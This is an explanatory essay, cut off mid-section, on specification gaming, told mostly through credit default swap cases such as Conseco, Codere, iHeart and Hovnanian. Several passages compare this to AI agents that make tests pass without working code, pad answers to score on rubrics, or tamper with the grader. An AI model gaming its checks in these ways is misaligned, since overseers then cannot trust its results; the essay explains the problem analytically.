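# Specification gaming by agents who can trigger the conditions they are paid on

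## Contracts that pay on an event the agent can cause

Some contracts pay when a stated event occurs, and sometimes the party who collects can make the event occur. Suppose a bus driver bets a colleague $100, at nine to one, that the 8:15 will reach the station late on Friday. The colleague checks the records, sees that the 8:15 runs late one day in ten, and accepts the bet as fair. On Friday the driver is driving the 8:15 and stops on the way for coffee. The bus arrives late, so the colleague owes $900. They had never discussed what would have to cause the delay.

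AI researchers call this kind of behaviour specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as satisfying the letter of an objective without achieving what its author intended. One of their examples is a student who copies another student's homework to get a good mark. The Alignment Forum's *Reward hacking* entry treats the two terms as synonyms.

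Specification gaming is a recent name for an old behaviour, and finance has an unusually full record of it. Credit default swaps are contracts that pay when a company or a state defaults. Investors holding them have arranged defaults, postponed them and fought over what counted as one, for sums large enough that the losers sued and the industry redrafted its rules. Developers of AI agents face a similar problem when they set a condition for success and give the work to a system that can often meet the condition without doing the work.

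### How a credit default swap works

A credit default swap (CDS) is a contract between two parties about the debt of a third. The protection buyer pays a premium every quarter, and the protection seller promises compensation if the third party, the reference entity, suffers a credit event. *Credit Derivatives* (Mengle, 2007) lists the events that the two sides choose from when they make the deal. Failure to pay is the most common. Bankruptcy applies to companies but not to states. Restructuring covers steps a borrower takes instead of defaulting outright, such as cutting the interest rate or delaying repayment. The buyer and seller do not need the reference entity's consent.

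*Credit Default Swap Auctions* (Helwege, Maurer and colleagues, 2009) gives a simple example. An investor buys five years of protection on $10 million of a company's bonds for $25,000 a quarter, or 1 percent a year. If the company survives, the investor has spent $500,000 and collects nothing. If the company defaults and its bonds are then worth 40 cents on the dollar, the seller pays the investor the other 60 cents, $6 million in total, and the premiums stop.

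Most credit default swaps (CDS) follow standard terms published by the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), an industry body. ISDA's *CDS Market Dynamics* (2026) puts trading in 2025 at a record $41.8 trillion. Of that, $2.8 trillion was in contracts on a single borrower, and the rest was in contracts on indices, which bundle many borrowers together. Anyone hoping to arrange a credit event will mostly look to single-borrower contracts, because one borrower's decision determines the whole payout.

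The payout depends on what the defaulted debt is worth. In the early market, the buyer handed over a bond and received its full face value. This stopped working once there was more protection than debt. Helwege and colleagues report $65 billion of CDS on General Motors at one point, about $20 billion more than the company owed. If every buyer had to deliver a bond, competition for the limited supply would drive the price up. So the industry moved to an auction that sets one price for everybody, and the seller now pays the difference between face value and that price in cash.

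The auction for the bank Lehman Brothers on October 10, 2008, shows the procedure. In the morning, 14 dealers each posted prices at which they would buy and sell $5 million of Lehman bonds. The administrators struck out the quotes that crossed, averaged the better half of the remainder and got 9.75 cents on the dollar. The dealers also filed requests, for themselves and their customers, to buy or sell bonds at the final price. These requests netted to $4.92 billion of bonds for sale. In the second stage, bidders offered to buy those bonds, and the administrators filled the highest bids first until they had placed all $4.92 billion. The last bid they needed was 8.625 cents, which became the price for every contract in the auction. A seller of protection on $10 million of Lehman debt therefore owed about $9.14 million.

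Lehman was bankrupt, and after a bankruptcy, bonds of the same rank are worth about the same, whatever their interest rate or maturity. But when a solvent company misses one payment, some of its debt may trade at full value while a long bond with a low interest rate trades far below it. Sellers in the auction can deliver any eligible bond or loan, so they pick the cheapest, and bidders bid with this in mind. The auction price therefore follows the reference entity's lowest-priced eligible debt, called the cheapest-to-deliver debt, and the size of the payout depends on that price.

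Solus Alternative Asset Management's *Complaint*, filed in a 2018 lawsuit over the homebuilder Hovnanian's plan to miss a payment on purpose, explains how the payout depends on bond prices. If the cheapest note fetches 97 cents on the dollar in the auction, sellers of protection owe only 3 cents on the dollar. People who bet on a default therefore need the company to have a cheap bond as well as miss a payment, because a default pays them almost nothing if all the company's debt trades near face value.

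### What insurance does differently

Helwege and colleagues describe a credit default swap (CDS) as essentially an insurance policy on corporate debt, and it works like one for a bank that has lent money to the company. But insurers long ago faced policyholders who could cause the event they were paid on, and the law gave insurers protections that sellers of CDS do not have.

One safeguard is the requirement of an insurable interest, which means you may insure only against a loss that would fall on you. The British Parliament imposed it on marine insurance in 1746, complaining that people with no stake in a voyage had taken out policies and that great numbers of ships had then been fraudulently lost. Britain's *Life Assurance Act 1774* extended the rule to lives and other events. It voids any policy whose holder has no interest in the event and limits what other holders can recover to the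 value of their interest. The limit matters as much as the ban, because someone who can never receive more than the loss itself has no reason to cause it.

Insurers also ordinarily refuse to pay for damage that the policyholder causes deliberately. A homeowner has an insurable interest in the house but still cannot collect after burning it down. Solus Alternative Asset Management drew the comparison in its lawsuit, arguing that nobody could price home insurance if owners were free to commit arson and collect.

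A CDS buyer need not own any of the debt, which Bolton and Oehmke (2013), in *Strategic Conduct in Credit Derivative Markets*, treat as the fundamental difference from insurance. A CDS position held without the debt is called "naked". Fletcher (2019), in *Engineered Credit Default Swaps*, examined deals in which CDS holders had worked with a borrower to secure the result they wanted. The standard contract at the time did not prohibit these deals and contained nothing like the arson rule. A review of Fletcher's article in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, likened the practice to "insurance fraud, minus insurance regulation".

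There are reasons to leave the market open to people who own no debt. Mengle, who was ISDA's head of research, argued that an investor who thinks a company is weaker than other investors believe can act on that view by buying protection, and that such trading makes prices more informative and contracts easier to buy and sell. An insurable-interest rule would shut that investor out. The European Union has nonetheless barred investors since November 2012 from buying protection on a member state's debt unless they hold that debt or something that moves closely with it.

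Owning the debt is a weaker safeguard if nothing limits how much protection the lender can buy. Suppose a lender is owed $10 million and holds CDS on $30 million. If the company defaults and its debt is worth 40 cents on the dollar, the lender loses $6 million on the loan and collects $18 million on the swaps. Bolton and Oehmke call such a lender an empty creditor, a term from the legal scholars Henry Hu and Bernard Black. In Bolton and Oehmke's model, a modest amount of protection makes lenders more willing to lend because it strengthens their position in later negotiations. Once the protection is worth more than the company could offer in a renegotiation, the lender prefers to force a default. The evidence they review mostly fits the model. One study found that bankruptcies and downgrades became more likely after creditors bought protection. Another found that companies with traded CDS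 had more trouble reducing their debts out of court, but a third found no significant effect on restructurings.

### A condition that stands in for something else

The seller of a credit default swap (CDS) intends to take on the risk that a company becomes unable to pay its debts. Inability to pay is hard to observe and easy to dispute, so the contract uses a missed payment above a set size instead. In a note on how the industry rules on credit events, ISDA (2012) pointed out that a credit event does not necessarily mean the reference entity is in default on any of its obligations, and that some defaults are not credit events.

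A gap of this kind is tolerable when nobody involved can exploit it. The colleague's records were a good guide to the 8:15 on days when the driver had no bet on it. Designers of betting markets usually assume that their customers can't affect an event, though they may know more about it than the public. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) drops that assumption and gives the example of a congressional staffer who can both predict a vote and influence it. In every case of specification gaming, someone cares about one thing but pays an agent on a stated condition that stands in for it, and the agent can act on that condition directly.

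Agents can act on different things, and the differences matter for any remedy. The obvious one is whether the event occurs, as when the driver stops for coffee or a company with money in the bank skips an interest payment.

An agent may also control how much the event pays. If the bet had paid $10 for every minute of delay, the driver would have delayed longer. The payout on a CDS depends on the auction price, so a protection buyer gains from a new bond that will trade at a low price, or from low bids in the auction itself. Bolton and Oehmke note that protection buyers try to push the auction price down and sellers try to push it up, so the auction rules keep the final price within a fixed distance of the first-stage average. This limit does not entirely remove the problem. In one study they cite, auction prices were on average about 6 percent below the bonds' market price.

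Payment also depends on who or what judges whether the event has happened. The driver, for example, could have put the station clock forward. For credit default swaps (CDS), the judge is the Determinations Committee, a panel of dealers and investors, some of whom may hold positions of their own. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees say they apply the standard terms to the facts of each case and decide whether to hold an auction.

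AI agents can have the same kinds of control. A coding agent may be able to make the required tests pass without writing a working program, or pad an answer so that it scores higher on a rubric (a written list of grading criteria). It may also be able to interfere with the grader, which is the program, model or person that decides whether it succeeded. When an agent changes the process that computes its reward, researchers call it reward tampering. Preventing one kind of manipulation does little to prevent the others. For example, even an honest committee has to count a payment that was really missed if the contract applies regardless of the reason.

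Sellers of protection can also game these contracts, since they gain when no credit event occurs. Fletcher describes buyers manufacturing defaults and sellers avoiding or negating them, and argues that regulators who look only at manufactured defaults miss much of the problem.

### When arranging the event pays

A small model makes it easier to compare these cases. Take a protection buyer who is thinking of arranging a credit event, and let

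- L be the payout, which is the amount insured times one minus the auction price;
- p be the chance that the event would have happened anyway;
- q be the chance that the judge refuses to count an arranged event;
- k be the total cost of arranging it.

A buyer who does nothing still has a chance p of collecting L, because the company may fail unaided. That is worth pL on average. A buyer who arranges the event collects L if the judge counts it, which happens with chance 1 − q. If the judge refuses, assume the buyer is back at the start, with the old chance p of a genuine event later. The arrangement is then worth (1 − q)L + qpL on average. Subtract the pL that the buyer had without lifting a finger, and what remains is the gain from arranging. It is worth doing when that gain exceeds the cost:

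**(1 − p)(1 − q)L > k**

The scheme adds money only when the event would not have happened by itself and the judge lets it count. Premiums already paid do not affect this gain, since the buyer has spent them either way.

In a hypothetical deal, a buyer holds protection on $100 million of debt, the auction price will be 50 cents on the dollar, the company had a one-in-ten chance of defaulting anyway, and arranging the default costs $5 million. L is therefore $50 million. If the judge always counts the event, so that q = 0, the gain is 0.9 × $50 million = $45 million, or $40 million after costs. For the judge alone to make the scheme unprofitable, (1 − q) × $45 million must be less than $5 million, so q must exceed about 0.89. If a committee rejected three in four arranged defaults, the buyer would still profit on average.

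The result is much more sensitive to the other terms. With an auction price of 97 cents, as in the example from the Solus lawsuit, L is only $3 million and the gain $2.7 million, so the scheme loses money even with a judge who counts everything. In this example, the scheme breaks even at an auction price of about 94 cents. It also depends on the size of the position. Persuading a company to skip a payment may cost much the same whether the buyer holds protection on $10 million or on $100 million, but with $10 million the gain is only $4.5 million and the scheme fails. An agent who can add to the bet before triggering the payout can usually make it large enough for the scheme to work.

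The smaller p, the chance of a natural default, the more an arranged default adds, so on this count healthy companies are the best targets. Their debt tends to trade near face value, though, which protects them by keeping L small unless someone creates a cheaper bond.

The model also shows why the insurance rules work so well. Suppose the buyer owns the debt and would lose exactly L on it in a default. Arranging the default then adds (1 − p)L to the buyer's expected losses, which are included in k. The gain on the left-hand side never exceeds this amount, even when q is zero, so the buyer cannot profit from arranging the default and nobody has to investigate motives. A rule against deliberate losses acts on q instead, so its effectiveness depends on how well the judge can find out what caused the loss.

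Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, state a similar condition for traders who bet on an asset's price and then trade the asset to move it. The manipulation pays when the gain on the bet exceeds the cost of the trade, an idea they take from a 1992 paper by Praveen Kumar and Duane Seppi. Their full model also includes other people's reactions, which the inequality here omits. The more often traders expect a manipulator, the less a late trade moves the price, so the manipulator does best by manipulating only some of the time. In the CDS market, sellers who expect arranged defaults can charge a higher premium or decline to sell. The inequality also gives natural and arranged events the same payout, which makes arranged events look more profitable than they are, because a real collapse usually leaves the debt worth far less than a staged missed payment does.

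The inequality also leaves out penalties, which can change the answer considerably. In the example, if the buyer must pay a $50 million fine whenever the judge refuses to count the event, the chance of refusal, q, needed to stop the scheme drops from about 0.89 to about 0.42. The omission may matter less for CDS, because Fletcher argued that existing US law against market manipulation did not cover these deals, though regulators disagreed. For an AI agent that can satisfy a test with a few lines of code, k may be close to zero, and without a penalty the inequality then holds unless refusal is certain.

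The inequality also leaves out reputation and conscience. Dealers may stop doing business with an investor who arranges a default, and many people would not arrange one for any amount of money. The inequality shows when the scheme is profitable, but not how many agents would go through with it.

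## 2000–2016: from disputed defaults to arranged defaults

### Conseco and the restructuring clause

In September 2000 Conseco, a life insurer, announced that it would restructure $2.8 billion of debt. Its banks gave it three more months to repay in return for a higher interest rate, a new corporate guarantee and extra covenants (promises about how a borrower will run its business). The banks may not have lost anything, and the rating agency Moody's did not class the deal as a default. But ISDA's 1999 terms counted any restructuring as a credit event, so banks that had bought protection on Conseco demanded payment.

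According to The Economist's *The swaps emperor's new clothes* (2001), the sellers objected that a lender could approve a restructuring and then collect a payout on it. Nobody established that the banks had agreed to the extension for that reason. A 2003 report by the Bank for International Settlements reviewed the case and said only that lenders had "allegedly" triggered the event on purpose. Conseco did need the extra time. GlobalCapital's *Conseco Keeps Turnings Corner* reports that many dealers had feared a default that spring, when bids for the company's loan fell as low as the 50s.

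The banks' next step was less ambiguous. Auctions had not yet been introduced, so protection buyers still delivered bonds in exchange for full face value. The 1999 terms accepted any bond with up to 30 years to run. Because Conseco had not gone bankrupt, its long bonds still traded well below its shorter debt, and some banks bought the cheap long bonds and delivered them. A bank could collect for a large loss on a bond it had only just bought, even though the loan it had been protecting was arguably safer than before.

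ISDA responded in the spring of 2001 with the modified restructuring clause. According to Packer and Zhu's *Contractual terms and CDS pricing* (2005), a buyer could now deliver only debt that fell due within 30 months of the end of the CDS. Changes to a loan from a single bank also no longer triggered the contract, so a bank could not rewrite its own loan and then claim a payout. A group of banks that granted a three-month extension would still have triggered it.

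The remedy therefore mainly reduced the size of the payout, as prices show. Packer and Zhu compared quotes for contracts on the same borrower that differed only in the restructuring clause. Contracts with the 1999 clause cost on average 2.8 percent more than those with the 2001 clause, and almost all of that gap came from the larger payout traders expected after a credit event. Contracts with no restructuring clause were about 7.5 percent cheaper than those with the 1999 clause. These differences are modest, and they reflect what traders thought the clauses were worth, not how often anyone abused them.

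The new clause also did not apply to contracts already signed under the old one. Berndt, Jarrow and Kang (2005), in *Restructuring Risk in Credit Default Swaps*, found that half the quotes they counted on US companies between May 2001 and January 2003 still used the 1999 clause. From February 2003 the share fell to about a tenth. In June 2002 Xerox, the copier company, repaid its banks $2.8 billion early, and they extended the remaining $4.2 billion of its loan by 30 months. According to GlobalCapital's *The Cost Of Restructuring*, most outstanding contracts predated the reform, so buyers could deliver a Xerox bond due in 2016 that traded at 70 cents on the dollar. They could gain 30 cents on the dollar even though Xerox had not missed a payment.

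The BIS report compared CDS with an alternative, credit insurance, in which the insurer investigates each claim and pays only for the lender's actual loss. Such terms would have stopped the Conseco trade, but they make payment slower and less certain. In the Hollywood Funding case, insurers had covered investors in a series of films and then refused to pay, arguing in part that the producers had not made the required number. CDS buyers wanted prompt payment without an argument over causes, and the standard terms provided it.

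Part of the market dropped restructuring as a trigger for CDS payouts. JP Morgan Chase announced in August 2002 that it would stop using restructuring clauses in the CDS that hedged its own corporate loans. In North America, restructuring ceased to be a standard credit event in April 2009, according to *The Empty Creditor Hypothesis* (Mengle 2009). This closed the route the Conseco banks had used, but it created a problem the BIS had foreseen six years earlier, which is that a lender whose protection pays on bankruptcy but not on restructuring has more reason to prefer bankruptcy.

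### Amherst pays off the bonds

Conseco's lenders had been able to trigger the credit event that obliged sellers of protection on its debt to pay out. In 2009, a small firm in Austin, Texas, showed that sellers can also prevent a credit event.

The contracts covered bonds backed by subprime mortgages, originally worth $335 million and mostly on homes in California. By March 2009 only $29 million of the loans remained, half of it delinquent or in default, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted by Calculated Risk (2009). J.P. Morgan, RBS and Bank of America expected the bonds to become worthless and bought protection, paying as much as 80 to 90 cents for each dollar of cover. J.P. Morgan bought its protection from Amherst Holdings.

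In April a loan servicer called Aurora bought the remaining mortgages at Amherst's request and paid off the bonds in full. The bonds could no longer default, so the swaps were worthless and the banks lost what they had paid for them. Investment Linebacker (2009), quoting the same report, puts the bonds' market value at about $3 million and the redemption at $27 million. Amherst would not discuss its arrangement with Aurora but did not deny taking this approach. J.P. Morgan lost millions, people familiar with the matter told the Journal, and the other two banks lost little.

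Redeeming bonds worth $3 million for $27 million made sense only because of the swaps. HuffPost's *Wall Street Banks Blindsided Gambling with Monies Entrusted to Them* puts the protection on these bonds at about $130 million. If the bonds were worth 11 cents on the dollar, sellers of that protection faced losses of about $116 million, while redemption cost only about $24 million more than the bonds were worth. It is unclear how much of the protection Amherst itself had sold. HousingWire's *Viewpoint* says the sellers were Amherst's clients.

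The ratio of protection to bonds matters more than the exact sums. A seller who redeems the bonds early loses the difference between face value and market value on each dollar of bonds, whereas a seller who lets them fail pays that same difference on each dollar of protection sold. Redemption is therefore profitable as soon as a seller has sold more protection than there are bonds left. The banks had correctly judged that the mortgages were bad, but they had bought nearly five dollars of protection for every dollar of bonds, apparently without considering who might find it cheaper to pay the bonds off.

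### A committee to decide

Until 2009 the two parties to each contract had to decide between themselves whether a credit event had occurred, and they went to court if they disagreed. After the City of Moscow delayed payments in 1998, courts made protection sellers pay because some contracts did not include a grace period. Two buyers of protection on the same borrower could get different outcomes, depending on their contracts and their judge.

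That became impractical once the industry settled contracts by auction, because an auction sets one price for everybody and so requires one decision on whether a credit event has occurred. In 2009, as auctions became a standard feature of the contracts, ISDA gave that decision to regional Determinations Committees. Anyone in the market can put a question to a committee, though Carruzzo, Zide and King (2018), in *Opportunistic Credit Default Swap Strategies*, note that it considers only events from the previous 60 days.

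In the original design, each committee had 15 voting members: ten dealers and five investors. A ruling on a credit event required 12 votes, so the dealers could not decide alone and any four members could block a decision. If neither answer reached 12 votes, the question went to three outside reviewers, who heard arguments from both sides and whose decision bound the market.

Committee members could hold positions in the contracts they ruled on, and they did not have to step aside. This conflict of interest was a deliberate compromise, because the firms that understand CDS well are mostly the firms that trade them. The supermajority requirement, the mix of dealers and investors, and the published votes were meant to keep any one member's interest from deciding the outcome. These safeguards reduced the risk of a biased ruling on the facts, but the committee had no power to consider whether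 an event that met the definitions was the kind the parties had meant to cover.

The committee also made each ruling more consequential, because a single decision now settled every standard contract on a borrower. Before 2009, someone who arranged a credit event might have won against one counterparty and lost against another.

### Greece tries not to trigger

At Conseco the contracts paid although the lenders had arguably lost nothing. Greece nearly produced the reverse.

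In early 2012 Greece was asking private bondholders to exchange their bonds for new ones worth far less. European policymakers wanted the exchange to count as voluntary so that it would not trigger CDS payouts. They feared that CDS sellers would be unable to pay and that the losses would spread through the banking system, as they had threatened to do in 2008 when the insurer AIG could not meet its obligations on the CDS it had sold. Under ISDA's terms, a restructuring is a credit event only if it binds all holders of the debt, so an exchange that each bondholder had agreed to would not count, however large the losses.

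The committee for Europe took up the question in March 2012 and at first found no credit event. Greece then used collective action clauses, which allow a large enough majority of bondholders to bind the rest. Because this made the exchange compulsory for the holdouts, the committee ruled that a credit event had occurred. The committee had applied the same definition to new facts, though people often call the second ruling a reversal.

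Bolton and Oehmke think policymakers misjudged the matter. Bondholders with protection would be compensated if the swaps paid, so they had good reason to accept the exchange. Officials argued that the restructuring should not trigger the swaps, which made it uncertain whether the protection was worth anything and delayed the negotiations. The feared contagion did not occur, and the contracts settled in an orderly way.

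Neither Greece nor the officials were parties to these contracts, but they could shape the event to fit the wording and had a public reason to do so. A bank that held Greek bonds and had bought protection on them nearly suffered a very large loss that its protection did not cover. The committee read the wording literally, which nearly left the bank unpaid but led to payment once the clauses were used. ISDA's 2014 definitions addressed a related weakness by letting protection buyers deliver what they received in exchange when a state replaces its old bonds in a restructuring.

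### Lenders who gain from failure

By this time Henry Hu and Bernard Black had drawn attention to the "empty creditor", a lender who can gain from a default because they have bought protection against it. Besides collecting interest, a lender can waive a breach of the loan's terms, extend a deadline, or refuse to do either. Law and loan agreements leave these choices to lenders on the assumption that lenders want their borrowers to survive. A lender who has bought protection still has these choices, but someone else bears the losses.

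In the extreme case, a creditor holds more default protection than debt. Hu (2018), in *Corporate Distress, Credit Default Swaps, and Defaults*, gives the example of a creditor who has lent $50 million and bought $200 million of protection. Such a creditor can bring on the default by refusing the borrower's request for more time, as any lender may.

The borrower usually can't detect this in advance. A central database records almost every CDS, but outsiders can't look up a particular fund's holdings. US bankruptcy courts have required some creditors to disclose such positions since December 2011, but only after the company is already bankrupt.

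*Credit Default Swaps and the Empty Creditor Problem* (Bolton and Oehmke, 2010) models how modest protection makes lenders more willing to lend. In the model, a company borrows for a project whose cash flows outsiders cannot verify, so it may falsely claim that it cannot repay in order to get its debt reduced. It gains less from this when the lender has protection.

But lenders buy too much of it. To see why, suppose a company cannot make this year's payment. If it closes, the lender recovers $30 million. If it stays open, it can eventually pay the lender up to $100 million if its prospects are good and up to $60 million if they are poor, and the two are equally likely. The company offers the lender no more than it must.

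If the lender holds enough swaps to guarantee it $60 million in total after a default, the company has to offer $60 million, which it can always afford, and it stays open. If the guarantee is $100 million, the company pays that amount when its prospects are good. When they are poor, it can't offer enough and closes, and the lender collects $70 million from the swaps in addition to the $30 million it recovers. This happens half the time, so a fair premium is $35 million, which leaves the lender with $65 million.

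Since $65 million is more than $60 million, the lender buys the larger amount of protection. But half the time, a business that could have paid $60 million is now closed and yields only $30 million. On average, the lender and the company together lose $15 million, and the company alone loses more than that because the lender gains. The company closes too often even though the sellers of protection foresee this, charge a fair price and break even.

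Bolton and Oehmke concluded that taking away protected lenders' votes would be a mistake, because it would remove their useful firmness as well as the harmful kind. They preferred disclosure, because a loan agreement could limit the lender's CDS positions if the borrower could see them.

It has been much harder to show that empty creditors caused particular bankruptcies. Bolton and Oehmke list suspected cases, from the British telecoms manufacturer Marconi in 2001 and 2002 to General Motors and Chrysler in 2009. One of them is the energy company Mirant, which failed in 2003 after its main lender, Citigroup, rejected a plan to reorganise outside bankruptcy. CFO magazine reported that other creditors suspected Citigroup had bought protection, while Citigroup said it did not expect the plan to restore Mirant's solvency. A lender with no CDS might have voted the same way, so the vote alone does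 not show whether protection influenced Citigroup's decision.

ISDA published Mengle's rebuttal of the theory in 2009. He argued that if protection made lenders refuse restructurings, restructurings should have become rarer as the CDS market grew. Instead, they made up a larger share of defaults in 2008 than in the waves around 1990 and 2001. Of 21 companies that restructured out of court between January 2008 and mid-2009, 11 had actively traded CDS and 10 did not. Four later went bankrupt, two from each group.

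Mengle also calculated what it would cost to bet on a company's failure. In November 2008, a buyer of protection on the paper company Abitibi had to pay 83 percent of the insured amount up front, plus 5 percent a year. Someone who held $10 million of Abitibi's debt and wanted $20 million of protection would have paid $16.6 million up front. Abitibi failed the following March, but if it had survived, the buyer would have lost most of that money.

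The figures on restructuring are weak evidence because they do not include how many of the companies that went straight into bankruptcy had traded CDS. Marti Subrahmanyam co-authored a later study that found more bankruptcies after CDS trading began. When he restated the theory in the Financial Times, ISDA repeated its 2009 figures and called the new evidence "interesting but not conclusive".

The argument about cost is better, because someone who pays 83 cents for a contract that returns at most a dollar can gain at most 17 cents, however certain they make the default. Prices protect sellers when everybody already expects the company to fail, but much less when the company looks likely to survive and cover is cheap, as with the homebuilder Hovnanian in 2017.

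Mengle added that he could not see how a protection buyer would make bankruptcy more likely except by voting against a rescue. Within four years, another way had emerged that didn't require a vote.

### Paying a company to pay late

Codere ran betting parlours and racetracks in eight countries in Europe and Latin America. In 2013, after several quarters of losses, it was trying to restructure about €1 billion of debt. GSO Capital Partners, a credit fund owned by the investment firm Blackstone, had bought protection against a Codere default and offered the company a loan. The loan reportedly required Codere to hold back an interest payment until the grace period had run out.

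Codere paid late, the Determinations Committee ruled that a failure to pay had occurred, and GSO reportedly received $15.6 million. Carruzzo and colleagues explain why the company could cooperate without serious harm to itself. A missed payment of $1 million is enough to trigger most CDS, while a company's other loan agreements usually tolerate a much larger one before those lenders can demand their money back. A company can therefore default under the swaps without defaulting under most of its other agreements.

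Conseco's banks had been responding to a borrower that needed more time, whereas Codere's late payment served only to trigger the swaps. GSO secured it by offering Codere a loan on good terms, without having to own enough debt to block a rescue or persuade anyone that the company was insolvent.

Some people in the market defended the arrangement as a new source of finance for companies in trouble. It gave Codere money it needed, and Carruzzo and colleagues credit the deal with preventing further deterioration. The money came from the protection sellers, however, who had charged for the risk that Codere would be unable to pay but not for the risk that someone would give it a reason not to pay. If sellers raise premiums to cover that second risk, banks that only want to insure their loans also pay more. Fletcher weighed both sides and judged these transactions largely harmful, because they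 impose costs on people outside the CDS market and damage trust in financial markets generally.

### Keeping a company alive for long enough

Most CDS expire on a fixed date, and a default after that date triggers no payout. A seller who can keep a struggling company from defaulting before then owes nothing.

RadioShack, an American electronics chain, was close to bankruptcy when it announced new financing on October 3, 2014. The investors included the hedge fund Standard General, RadioShack's largest shareholder. The money let the company stock its shops for the holidays. It filed for bankruptcy on February 5, 2015.

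RadioShack's unsecured creditors alleged in court that the investors behind the rescue had "reportedly sold" protection on the company that would cost them heavily if it defaulted before December 20, 2014. RadioShack filed for bankruptcy 47 days after that date. Standard General dismissed the allegations as "conspiracy theories" and pointed out that it had bought some protection to hedge RadioShack bonds it owned. Hu observes that outsiders could not check these claims because no reliable figures for the fund's position were public.

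The timing is suggestive, but a lender might also have financed a retailer through its busiest season and then given up after poor sales. Press reports emphasized the volume of swaps on RadioShack, which a Bloomberg headline put at $25 billion. Economists at the consulting firm NERA used the case to argue that a large volume of outstanding CDS does not by itself show that anybody forced or delayed a default. They seem right, since every contract has a buyer and a seller, and a large market therefore creates strong interests on both sides. Showing that a rescue was really a CDS trade would require knowing the rescuers' net positions and whether the loan made sense without those positions.

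In the dispute over Norske Skog, a Norwegian paper company, each side accused the other of having such a position. The company owed about €1 billion and proposed to exchange its unsecured notes due in 2016 and 2017 for notes due in 2019. GSO and another fund, Cyrus Capital Partners, owned many of the unsecured notes and supported the plan. Holders of the secured notes, including the hedge fund BlueCrest, opposed it, and their trustee, Citibank, sued to stop it.

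Citibank alleged that GSO and Cyrus wanted to keep Norske Skog alive in the short run and collect when it failed later. A BlueCrest trader told the court that he believed GSO had sold protection that expired soon and bought protection that lasted longer. If the two amounts were equal, an early default would leave GSO roughly even, because it would pay out on the short contracts and collect on the long ones. If Norske Skog defaulted after the short contracts had expired, GSO would collect and owe nothing, so an investor in this position gains from a rescue that works for a year or two and then fails.

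Norske Skog's chief executive made the opposite accusation, that the main investor in the secured notes held a CDS position of 120 to 130 million that would pay if the company became insolvent. BlueCrest said its positions had been materially misstated. Its group of creditors declined to disclose them. Even Citibank, a large derivatives dealer, had to rely on press reports for its account of GSO's holdings.

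A court ruling in March 2016 effectively blocked the exchange, and GSO and Cyrus found another way to get money to the company. The short-dated protection that GSO had sold expired in June 2016, and Norske Skog filed for bankruptcy in December 2017. Citibank had predicted this sequence, but it would also be expected if lenders had tried and failed to save a declining paper company. The case settled before trial, so no court decided between the two accounts.

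### iHeart defaults to itself

The American radio company iHeart had some $20 billion of debt. Its wholly owned subsidiary, Clear Channel Holdings, held $57.1 million of the notes due on December 15, 2016. iHeart repaid every other holder that day but did not pay its subsidiary.

iHeart left a few notes unpaid because retiring the whole issue would have given certain creditors a claim on its assets under another agreement. The unpaid amount was below the $100 million at which its other lenders could have declared a default. Clear Channel, which held the unpaid notes, agreed not to enforce the debt for the time being but reserved the right to claim it later. iHeart was gaming the condition in the other agreement, and it triggered the swaps as a side effect.

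Protection sellers argued that this was not a failure to pay in any ordinary sense, because the company had the money, every outside investor had been paid, and the only unpaid creditor had agreed to wait. The committee instead applied the definitions, under which the notes counted as an obligation because they were borrowed money. The principal was due on December 15, with no extended grace period. Nobody had amended the notes to move the date, and a promise not to sue for now was not an amendment. The committee therefore ruled that a failure to pay had occurred on December 20.

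The auction in February 2017 set a price of 35.5 cents on the dollar, and about $154 million changed hands. Unlike a healthy company that skips a payment, iHeart was in deep financial trouble and its bonds already traded at low prices, so protection buyers were right about its finances, though they collected on a technicality. Carruzzo and colleagues found the outcome hard to reconcile with the spirit of the contracts but thought the committee's approach understandable. Traders need to know in advance what will count as a default, and that would be harder to predict if the committee weighed the purpose of each contract.

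A literal reading does not always favour buyers. Within weeks, unnamed market participants asked the committee to find a credit event at MBIA, a bond insurer. MBIA had guaranteed some notes and then acquired part of the issue. They treated the notes MBIA held as still unpaid. MBIA had documented that it had discharged the debt in full, and the committee readily rejected the claim.

The iHeart ruling made it easier to arrange a default. Codere's default had made an outside creditor wait for its money, but after iHeart it was clear that a company could default on a debt to its own subsidiary, harm no outside lender and still trigger every standard contract written on the company. A year later, Hovnanian's refinancing combined this kind of default with a loan from GSO.

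### Manufacturing, avoiding and negating

Fletcher sorts engineered CDS deals into three strategies. A protection buyer may manufacture a default, as GSO reportedly did at Codere. A protection seller may avoid one, usually by lending the company enough to last until the contracts expire, as RadioShack's creditors alleged had happened there. A seller may also negate the default, so that the swaps pay little or nothing even if the company fails.

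The same investor can use more than one of these strategies. If Citibank was right about Norske Skog, GSO was avoiding a default as a seller of short contracts while waiting for one as a buyer of long contracts. Conseco fits less well, because the banks' biggest advantage was choosing which bonds to deliver after the credit event. iHeart's missed payment was manufactured, except that no CDS holder is known to have asked for it, so a rule aimed only at investors who conspire with borrowers would not have covered it.

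Negation works because a CDS is tied to one named borrower. If that borrower's debt disappears, there is nothing to default on or deliver. Amherst did this by having its mortgage bonds paid off. With an ordinary company, it may be enough to move the debt to another company in the same group, which leaves the protection buyers insured against the default of a borrower that owes nothing. Traders call such a contract an orphan.

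When the British utility National Power split in two at the end of 2000, The Economist reported confusion over which of the new companies the swap sellers had insured. National Power split for reasons unrelated to the swaps, but by 2018 investors were designing refinancings with orphaned swaps in mind, including one for the newspaper publisher McClatchy.

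## 2017–2018: Hovnanian's planned default on its own subsidiary

Two months after the Determinations Committee ruled on iHeart, Ryan Mollett, a manager at GSO Capital Partners, began planning a default of the same kind. Judge Laura Taylor Swain's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2018) sets out the history. Mollett wanted GSO to buy protection on a company and then lend to that company cheaply. In return, the company would promise to miss a small payment on bonds held by one of its subsidiaries. In late February 2017, Mollett met the finance chief of Hovnanian, a large American homebuilder, at a conference and mentioned an idea for refinancing some of the company's debt.

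Hovnanian needed new financing because it had $369 million of unsecured notes due in 2019, and a covenant with other lenders barred it from using its cash to redeem most of them. If it did not refinance the 7 percent notes by October 2018, another $75 million of debt would fall due immediately. It had looked for lenders early in 2017 with little success.

### Two accounts of GSO's bet

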